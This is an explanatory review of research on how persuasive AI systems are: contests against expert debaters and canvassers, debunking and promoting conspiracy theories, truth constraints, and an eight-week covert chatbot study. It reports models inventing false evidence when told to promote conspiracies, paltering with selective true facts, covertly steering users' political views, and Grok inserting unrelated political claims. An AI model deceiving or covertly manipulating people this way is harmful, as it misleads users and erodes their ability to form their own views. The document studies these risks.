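The turn-by-turn records can also be used to check whether simulated people's beliefs change as real people's do. If they do, developers could train or test persuaders on simulated people, which is cheaper than recruiting real ones. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary language models simulate people poorly. A persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" moved them more than GPT-5's arguments did. Such repetition raised one simulated person's belief on internet censorship from 0.03 to 0.92. A simulated person with an explicit network of related beliefs, updated after each message,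 resisted the repetition. A persuader trained against the ordinary kind could learn tricks that fail on people, and tests against it could be misleading about which models are dangerous.

### Persuading without a plan for the listener

A skilled human persuader is supposed to find out what the other person knows and wants before choosing what to say. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game to test whether OpenAI's o3 does this. "Theory of mind" is the ability to understand others' behaviour through what they believe and want.

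In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. The target likes some of the proposals' effects and dislikes others, but it knows only five of the nine facts about the proposals and at first prefers C. It switches to A if the persuader reveals two particular facts, but picks B if the persuader reveals everything. The persuader therefore has to withhold some facts to win, and which ones depends on the target. In one version the persuader can see what the target knows and values, while in the other it has to ask.

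The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, changed its choice only when the facts justified it, and ignored rhetoric. When o3 could see the program's knowledge and values, it won 65% of games, compared with 22% for human persuaders. When o3 had to ask about them, it won 6%, no better than chance, while people won 29%.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues then replaced the program with people, who were told to act on assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing correctly. When persuaders had to ask about the target's state of mind, o3 won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%. In a third experiment, targets acted on their own values, and o3 again did better than human persuaders. In both experiments with human targets, o3's lead was statistically significant only when the persuader could see the target's state of mind.

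The messages in the first experiment suggest how o3 approached the task. When the program's state was hidden, people asked it an average of 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. Like the models in the *Science* study that packed their conversations with claims, o3 supplied a lot of information without first finding out which parts would help. This worked poorly on the program because any extra fact might lead it to choose B. It worked better on people, either because they volunteered what they wanted or because they responded to how o3 phrased things.

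This also helps explain why personalisation added so little. Personal data is valuable when the outcome depends on exactly which facts a person lacks, as it did with the program. In an ordinary political conversation, offering a wide range of plausible reasons may persuade nearly as well as tailoring them to the person.

The program in these experiments gave little feedback, which may have hindered o3 in ways unrelated to understanding minds, such as by making it hard to keep track of what it had already learned. The researchers discarded 182 of the 413 games in the second experiment because the human target's first choice did not fit the assigned values. A model newer than o3, which dates from April 2025, might be able to plan around what a particular listener doesn't know. It could then use personal data in ways that o3 mostly could not, so the small effect of personalisation in these studies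 may not last.

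## Do AI systems out-argue skilled people?

Until 2026, the evidence suggested that AI systems and people were about equally persuasive. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 randomised experiments, totalling 53,977 participants, and found no overall difference. But given the publication date, and that the AI agents Huang and Wang had in mind included virtual assistants and robot journalists, few could have been modern chatbots.

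*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven papers that compared language models directly with people. The search covered papers up to May 2025, and the seven had 17,422 participants in total. On average, the models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is 0.6 points, with a plausible range from 1.4 points behind to 2.8 points ahead.

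The results varied considerably between studies, and chance could explain only about a quarter of the variation. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, seven tested a single written message, and two measured how effective people thought a message was instead of whether it changed their minds. In one of the seven papers, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat paid human persuaders at steering people taking a quiz towards both right and wrong answers.

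Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format and the topic explained the variation. None had a significant effect alone, but together they accounted for 82% of it. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from estimating five effects from twelve results. The advantage of conversation over a single message was 0.05 standard deviations when tested alone and 0.49 in the combined analysis. GPT-3 also appeared more persuasive than GPT-4 in the combined analysis.

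### Contests with experts

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested models against people chosen for their skill. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets. In the first three, targets rated their support for one of ten British policies, each stated with a drawback, such as keeping the monarchy even though it costs taxpayers money. Software then matched them with a human or an AI persuader for a text conversation, without telling them which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

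The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All had instructions to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the *Science* study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They faced four groups of people:

- *Random laypeople*: a representative sample of British online workers.
- *Tournament winners*: roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed in four elimination rounds over three weeks.
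- *Elite debaters*: people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, and the other groups had to use the same ones.
- *Professional canvassers*: staff of a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Group | People | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
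|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The best laypeople could win £10, while the other groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they compared with the AI, and this bonus averaged about £8. A lack of effort is therefore unlikely to explain their defeat.

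The debaters moved opinion 3.6 points further than random laypeople did, but the AI's lead over the debaters was larger. Despite their experience, the canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners, perhaps because they were used to talking to people in person.

An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI. Each person had only about 8 to 25 conversations, and the method pulls these uncertain estimates towards the group's average, which makes exceptional persuaders harder to spot. Without that adjustment, three people scored significantly above the AI, but chance alone would produce about 16 such results.

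The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial support for the policy and 3.7 among those with fairly high support. People who already agree have less room to move up the scale, which may explain part of that difference.

### Coaching the people and slowing the AI

If the debaters lost because they didn't know what worked, they should have improved after studying the AI. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the target. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

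The debaters then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by about 1 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the AI with its speed and reply length limited to roughly human levels. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. In the new condition, the researchers used software to delay the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and target an average length of 51 words.

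Models did not reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers reset each model's target every day:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations completed. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, its target for the rest would be (51 − 30) / 0.5, or 42 words.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. The slower AI was still as persuasive as world-class debaters who had spent weeks preparing.

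This is good evidence that the amount of text mattered, because the software randomly assigned targets to the fast or slow AI. But the experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A wait of a minute and a half between replies might also bore people.

### How much do the extra claims explain?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could fit more facts into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The analysis put the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

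Targets' ratings of their partners fit this explanation fairly well. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings by about 12 points each for strength of arguments and for how much targets learned, but by only 6 or 7 points for enjoyment and for feeling understood. Targets also found the slower AI more humanlike.

The number of claims explains the restricted AI's result less well. Even after coaching raised the debaters' output from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6, the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as they did but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their facts better or responded more closely to what the other person had said. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the restricted AI and compared persuaders who made the same number of claims, the estimated difference was 1.4 points in favour of human persuaders, though this could also have been due to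 chance.

The number of claims also doesn't measure their accuracy. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. If targets can't tell which claims are wrong, a persuader could get credit for being informative while making false claims.

### Giving money

People can change their answer on a rating scale without giving anything up, and earlier research had found that success at changing attitudes did not predict success at getting people to act. The fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Targets talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

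The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so they had a favourable cause. The AI, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, still raised more money than they did. Targets also rated it higher on every persuasive technique in the survey, including those its instructions did not mention.

In the first version of their paper, from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the AI raised average donations by 17 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6 pence, compared with a control conversation. They described the AI as nearly three times as effective, but that ratio was imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to 13 pence. They have since revised their donation estimates.

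The sums were also only fractions of a pound, and Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that people may decide differently about real donations. The firm's earlier donors had given about £36.50 each on average, which is a much bigger decision than giving up some of a bonus that a researcher has just provided.

### What was left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the targets to answer the questions again, which for most was about five to ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Targets from the donation experiment received another £1, and the AI no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

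The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and people who reply to such an invitation may differ from those who don't. But the result is consistent with the *Science* study, where about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If effects fade this way, a conversation six months before an election would make little difference to the vote, while one in the final days could matter. Nobody in these experiments had regular conversations with the same persuader, which might make the effect last longer.

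Some changes in belief may last longer. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. Those conversations were meant to correct beliefs about past events, so people may have had less reason to return to their old views than they would with opinions on policy.

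### Winning a debate and changing a mind

AI looks less dominant in formal debates. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing who the speakers were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters on average score. It generally scored higher than people for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

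The model was older than most of those in the expert contests, which may explain some of the difference. But a debate also measures something different from a private conversation, because an opponent can reply. Suppose the council's chatbot and a shopkeeper debate the Mill Street closure before an audience whose average support is 40. Alone, the chatbot would raise support to 50 and the shopkeeper would lower it to 30. If the audience hears both, support might stay at 40 and opinion on who won might be evenly split. The chatbot would then have a mediocre debate record, even though it could move people 10 points in private.

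Judges can also admire an argument without accepting its conclusion. Belluzzo and colleagues found that judges' opinions tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether that was the model or a person. Verdicts and changes of opinion are therefore related, but it isn't clear whether judges changed their minds because one side argued better, or thought it argued better because it had changed their minds.

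De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, found that an AI system can do well in a debate without persuading its opponent. In 28 of their debates, a person chose a topic and argued about it with GPT-4 Turbo, which followed formal debate rules. People reported winning fewer than half of these debates, but only 11% said they had changed their minds. De Wynter and Yuan had encouraged them to choose topics on which they held strong opinions, which may be why so few did.

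Listeners were much easier to persuade. De Wynter and Yuan turned the debates into audio with similar synthetic voices and played them to three groups of five people. Listeners who didn't know AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew. With so few listeners, this is weak evidence that disclosing AI involvement reduces persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

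In the same study, De Wynter and Yuan tested whether language models understand debates by having four models judge the transcripts, for example on whether a speaker had given reasons and whether those reasons supported the claim. Agreement between the models and trained human judges ranged from 0, the level expected by chance, to 0.6, while the human judges' agreement with one another averaged 0.86. The models were also less consistent, choosing the speaker whose arguments they gave the most points as the winner only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

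De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a system can argue convincingly without understanding the argument. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the models that judged the debates, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, had not taken part in them. Failing to apply a scoring guide as people do is also not quite the same as failing to understand. And all these models are old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems understand. It is still plausible that persuasion needs less understanding than one might expect, since o3 also persuaded people without first finding out much about them.

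### Would the lead survive outside a chat window?

The targets in the expert contests were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation they had agreed to have. The contests did not test whether people have such conversations in ordinary life. Linch gives the apparent scarcity of real-world effects more weight than the experiments, and places current AI between the average person and the average professional in persuasive skill. The disagreement is partly about what counts as persuasion, because Linch includes building relationships and capturing the attention of a mass audience, neither of which these experiments measured.

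The persuaders were also strangers to their targets. A friend or family doctor starts with trust that the debaters had no time to earn, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may not be more persuasive than such people. They also did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

The chat software may have put people at a further disadvantage. To keep out AI-generated text, it blocked pasting for everyone, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send far more text than the debaters did. The AI's lead depended on how much it could write and how fast, so these restrictions may have inflated the main result.

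Speech could narrow the gap for the same reason. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people speak at roughly 150, and an AI caller can't talk much faster and still be understood. People might also gain from their tone of voice or physical presence, though Hackenburg and colleagues point to studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening did not increase persuasion. The telephone experiment used only AI callers, so it can't show whether a good human canvasser would have done better.

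## Do false arguments from AI persuade as well as true ones?

AI's lead over human persuaders would be less worrying if it depended on the AI being right. An argument can be wrong because its conclusion is false or because its supporting claims are. The Mill Street chatbot, for example, could defend a true conclusion with invented figures, or a false one with accurate figures. Conspiracy theories make a good test because their conclusions are nearly always false, and researchers can check the supporting claims separately.

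### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The first results were encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections of conspiracy theories had been too general to answer each believer's own evidence. Many psychologists thought that people hold these theories to meet a need, such as a wish for certainty or control, which implied that evidence would hardly affect them. Participants described a theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against their reasons over three rounds.

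Belief fell 16.8 points further than in a control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points further in the second. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world moved by about 6 points. The effect that Linch says lasted two months comes from the first experiment. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

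In 2026, the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a merging error had added extra rows to the public data. The conclusions still seem sound. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and show a reduction in belief of about 20%, as before. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

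Beliefs about election fraud changed less. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 US election with 1,802 Republicans who thought there had been fraud in 2020. According to the supplementary tables, fact-based conversations lowered belief that fraud had changed the outcome by 3.7 points in the first experiment and 3.6 in the second. Participants' confidence in their own claims about fraud fell by 4.1 and 4.4 points. Arguments tailored to participants' values worked no better, and participants' expectations of a fair count in 2024 hardly changed. In the 2024 paper, belief in theories about the 2020 election had fallen by 10.6 points. The two studies recruited different people and used different control groups, so the gap could have several causes.

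Debunking can work even when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with the model reduced belief in participants' theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and about 6 compared with a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence. It more often urged caution and pointed out that unanswered questions are not proof of a plot.

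### Arguing in both directions

A model that can talk people out of a false belief might also be able to talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested both kinds of persuasion in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, January 2026, revised July). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence for whichever side it argued. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

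The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the fourth used newer models from four companies. The last column gives the share of checkable pro-theory claims that the fact-check rated as false.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
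| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

Without the truthfulness instruction, neither direction had a consistent advantage. GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, with or without OpenAI's safeguards.

Unlike the other three models, the fourth company's model, GPT-5.2, usually resisted when told to promote a theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, and participants' belief fell by 14 points as a result. All four models had the same instructions, so this shows that a capable model can resist such requests, but also that companies can't count on ordinary safeguards to make a model do so.

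Making more false claims did not clearly make a model more persuasive. Claude made false claims less than half as often as Gemini but raised belief more. Gemini also failed to follow the instruction more often (in 12% of conversations, compared with 3% for Claude), which may explain part of the gap.

Participants liked the misleading model better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model's, and said they got more new information from it. They also found it more collaborative and no more biased, and their trust in AI rose more. One reason may be that they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to contradict them.

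Debunking did produce more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The rating scale may account for some of this. The average participant started at 55, so a 40-point rise would have taken them to 95, near certainty, but a 40-point fall only to 15. Participants who started above 60 could not have risen 40 points.

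### Correction after persuasion

After a model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript, then rebutted each false claim. Belief dropped by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went from 49 to 99 after the persuasion, then to 10 after the correction.

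The persuasion may still have had a lasting effect even when people ended below their starting point. In the second experiment, where standard GPT-4o argued both for and against the theory, people whom the model misled and then corrected ended only about 3 points below their starting point, compared with about 13 points for those who heard only arguments against the theory.

The conditions were also unusually favourable to correction. The correction came within minutes, together with an admission that the AI might have lied, and the correcting model had access to exactly what the first one had said. Someone misled by a chatbot in private would rarely get any of this. The design can't separate the effect of the rebuttals from that of the admission.

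### What persuasion survives a truth rule

In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments, instead of allowing it to invent evidence. This cut the average rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.55, while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. This happened 14.8% of the time, often because the model began presenting accurate facts and ended up on the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.55, belief in the remaining 85.2% must have risen by about

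(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points

The model's failures to argue for the theory therefore account for a little under half of the drop from 11.9, and weaker persuasion accounts for the rest. This split is approximate, because the theories it failed to argue for may have been mainly the easiest to refute. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues limited their own comparison to conversations in which the model did argue for the theory, and found that its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's.

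They attribute much of what survived to paltering. Suppose the Mill Street resident half suspects that a property developer is behind the closure. A chatbot could truthfully tell her that a developer bought two shops on the street last year, that he met the council leader in March, and that the council has not published the minutes. It could leave out that the leader meets every property owner there and that this developer opposed the closure. Each statement would pass a fact-check, but together they would suggest that the developer was behind the closure.

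Some false claims also remained, roughly two in every three conversations (6% of about 12 checkable claims per conversation). But these probably don't explain most of the effect, because the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by 5.1 points, slightly more than the average. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as the rest.

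The evidence for the truth rule is weaker than a randomised comparison would be, because the second and third experiments recruited separate samples, with average ages of 59 and 48. The researchers also did not preregister the third experiment. But age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, and debunking worked about equally well in both samples, so the age difference is unlikely to explain the result.

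How well a truth rule works also depends on how accurate the model's information is. In the election experiments by Hause Lin's team, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who point out that such inaccuracies can spread even when models are explicitly told to be truthful.

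### What people would post

The truth had a clearer advantage in what participants said they would share. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share each one. After debunking, the proportion who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

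Promoting the theory had much less effect than debunking it on what people would post. The share who would post in favour of it rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and all three increases could have been due to chance. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did, even though the two changed private beliefs by similar amounts. Debunking made people more reluctant to post in favour of a theory even when it did not reduce their belief.

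People may be more careful in public because spreading a false story can damage their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs that AI induces would spread less than the private ratings suggest. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not ask anyone to publish a post, so they could not test this directly.

### What "no truth advantage" means

The samples were big enough to suggest that a large average advantage for the truth is unlikely with these models and participants. In the first experiment, the plausible range for the difference runs from a 4-point advantage for promoting the theory to a 1-point advantage for debunking it. In the second, it runs from a 1.7-point advantage for promoting it to a 3.6-point advantage for debunking it.

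True arguments may still have an advantage with people who have already made up their minds. Jones and colleagues tested this using questions with one correct answer. In their first experiment, GPT-4.5 won students over to a false answer 82% of the time and to a true one 76% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The students' average confidence in their original answers to these questions was only 21%. Across all four experiments, true arguments did better only when people were already very confident, perhaps because confident people know enough to test what they hear. Nobody in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiments firmly rejected the conspiracy theory at the start, so the results don't show that AI could persuade someone who is sure the moon landing happened that it was faked.

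The comparison also let both sides lie, which helps the side with less genuine evidence. And each participant heard only one side before giving the second rating. If two models had argued against each other, the debunking model could have challenged false claims as they came up, which might have given the true side an advantage that separate conversations could not show.

### Do people respond to evidence or to what looks like evidence?

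A hopeful interpretation of these experiments is that people change their minds in response to reasons. Believers moderated their views when a model addressed the evidence they gave, and a conversation worked better than a list of facts. People who had just accepted a false claim also gave it up when they heard a rebuttal.

A more worrying interpretation is that people respond to anything that looks like evidence because they cannot check it in time. In the first three experiments, the models made about 35 claims of all kinds in a typical conversation of five to six minutes, or roughly one every ten seconds. If participants could tell good claims from bad ones, some of them should have changed their beliefs a lot when the model debunked a theory and very little when it promoted one. Instead, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both cases, and frequent users changed theirs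 less.

The second reading fits the conversations better. People did reject false claims, but mostly after someone had told them which claims were false. Jones and colleagues found that people who repeatedly consulted an adviser also depended on outside help. Without feedback, an AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong AI's success rate in disagreements fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth. Even then, they thought the AI was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

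## Does AI persuasion change opinion outside paid experiments?

Participants in paid experiments have already agreed to listen. In ordinary life, a persuader has to reach people, hold their attention and change their minds, and the change then has to last and survive opposing arguments. The overall effect is roughly the product of the fractions of people who remain at each step, so it can be tiny even if the conversations are persuasive.

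Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, supply figures for most of these steps. They advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. In a separate survey experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. If both results held for 100,000 people who saw such an advertisement, the numbers would be:

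| Step | Fraction remaining | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the advertisement | – | 100,000 |
| Write at least two messages | 0.9% | 885 |
| Change their minds | 13% | 115 |
| Still hold the new opinion after five weeks | 38% | 44 |
| Keep it after hearing the other side | 50% (assumed) | 22 |

A conversation that persuades 13 people in every 100 would therefore have a lasting effect on about one in 4,500 of those who saw the invitation.

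The last fraction is a guess, because there is little evidence on how well such changes hold up when someone argues the other side. People do seem to resist less during the conversation itself if they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed it was an AI argued back less than those who believed it was a person, and it persuaded them more. Many thought there was little point in arguing with something whose position was fixed. But Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

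### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with conventional advertising. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the upper figure in the published version as $75.

The cheapest option was to recruit people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each conversation cost $2.39 in total. If 5% of people stay persuaded, that is 2.39 / 0.05, or about $48 per persuaded voter. Political practitioners said showing a conventional YouTube advertisement 1,000 times costs about $50. Chen and colleagues assumed it would persuade one viewer in 2,000, which gives $100 per persuaded voter.

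That assumption largely determines the result. People who have to watch a video in a survey pay more attention than ordinary viewers, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain in real life. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used 1% for the advertisement but assumed the chatbot would keep all of its effect. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per voter. It becomes cheaper than any chatbot option once it keeps just over 2% of its survey effect.

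Newer models may have lowered the chatbot's cost. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that models from 2025 raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. If the models' lasting effect grew in proportion, the $48 cost would fall to about $32.

A low price is of limited use if few people can be reached at that price. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so recruiting all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing their Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would gain about 57,000 votes.

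### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay for users' attention. David Rand, who co-authored the election experiments, told Futurism that companies could meaningfully change people's minds if they "put a thumb on the scale". A clumsy attempt would be easy to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

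Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

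- *Covert*: the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- *Control*: the chatbot had no such instruction.
- *Overt*: the chatbot had no such instruction, but at the end of the eight weeks the participant had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
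|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Effect on support for or opposition to $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of passages naming basic income (words) | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the main scale. On the question about $1,500 a month, plausible effects ranged from a 1.6-point shift away from the intended position to a 3.7-point shift toward it.

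One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even with these changes, 40% of the group never saw a mention.

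Low reach explains only part of the gap, however. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that figure gives the effect on the people whom the arguments reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is about a fifth of the overt effect. Failing to reach people therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and something else cut the remainder by about four-fifths.

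The brevity of the mentions is a likely cause, since a remark in a conversation about household bills leaves little room for evidence. The same covert approach had a larger effect when people had a reason to stay on the subject. Earlier in the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. When they secretly told it to present social media favourably, attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

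Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it, whereas the covert group might have heard its last argument weeks before. If the overt effect faded to about 40% of its initial size within a month, as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* study, it would be about 0.14, or four times the covert effect instead of ten times.

The covert group was slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the control group during the study, but they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, whereas paying customers who felt the same way could stop using the chatbot.

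A company that tried harder to persuade people might have more effect, because Velez and colleagues limited the chatbot to one mention per relevant conversation, removed some closing paragraphs that seemed forced, and did not train it to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. But the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and which has natural links to work, money and AI. Changing opinions about abortion or a party's candidate would probably be harder.

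### A small effect on a billion people

On Velez and colleagues' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations. At that rate, a user who had ten conversations a week would discuss it about once every five years on average. A company that wanted to change opinions on abortion would have to raise the subject itself and risk being noticed.

Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. It found that 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These shares are small, but 0.01% of a billion conversations would be 100,000 requests for advice on how to vote.

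More than a billion people use AI, and a one-point shift among a billion people would change ten million minds. This estimate holds only if every user is pushed equally in the same direction, no competing persuasion offsets the effect, and the true effect is one point. The experiment's results are also consistent with no effect.

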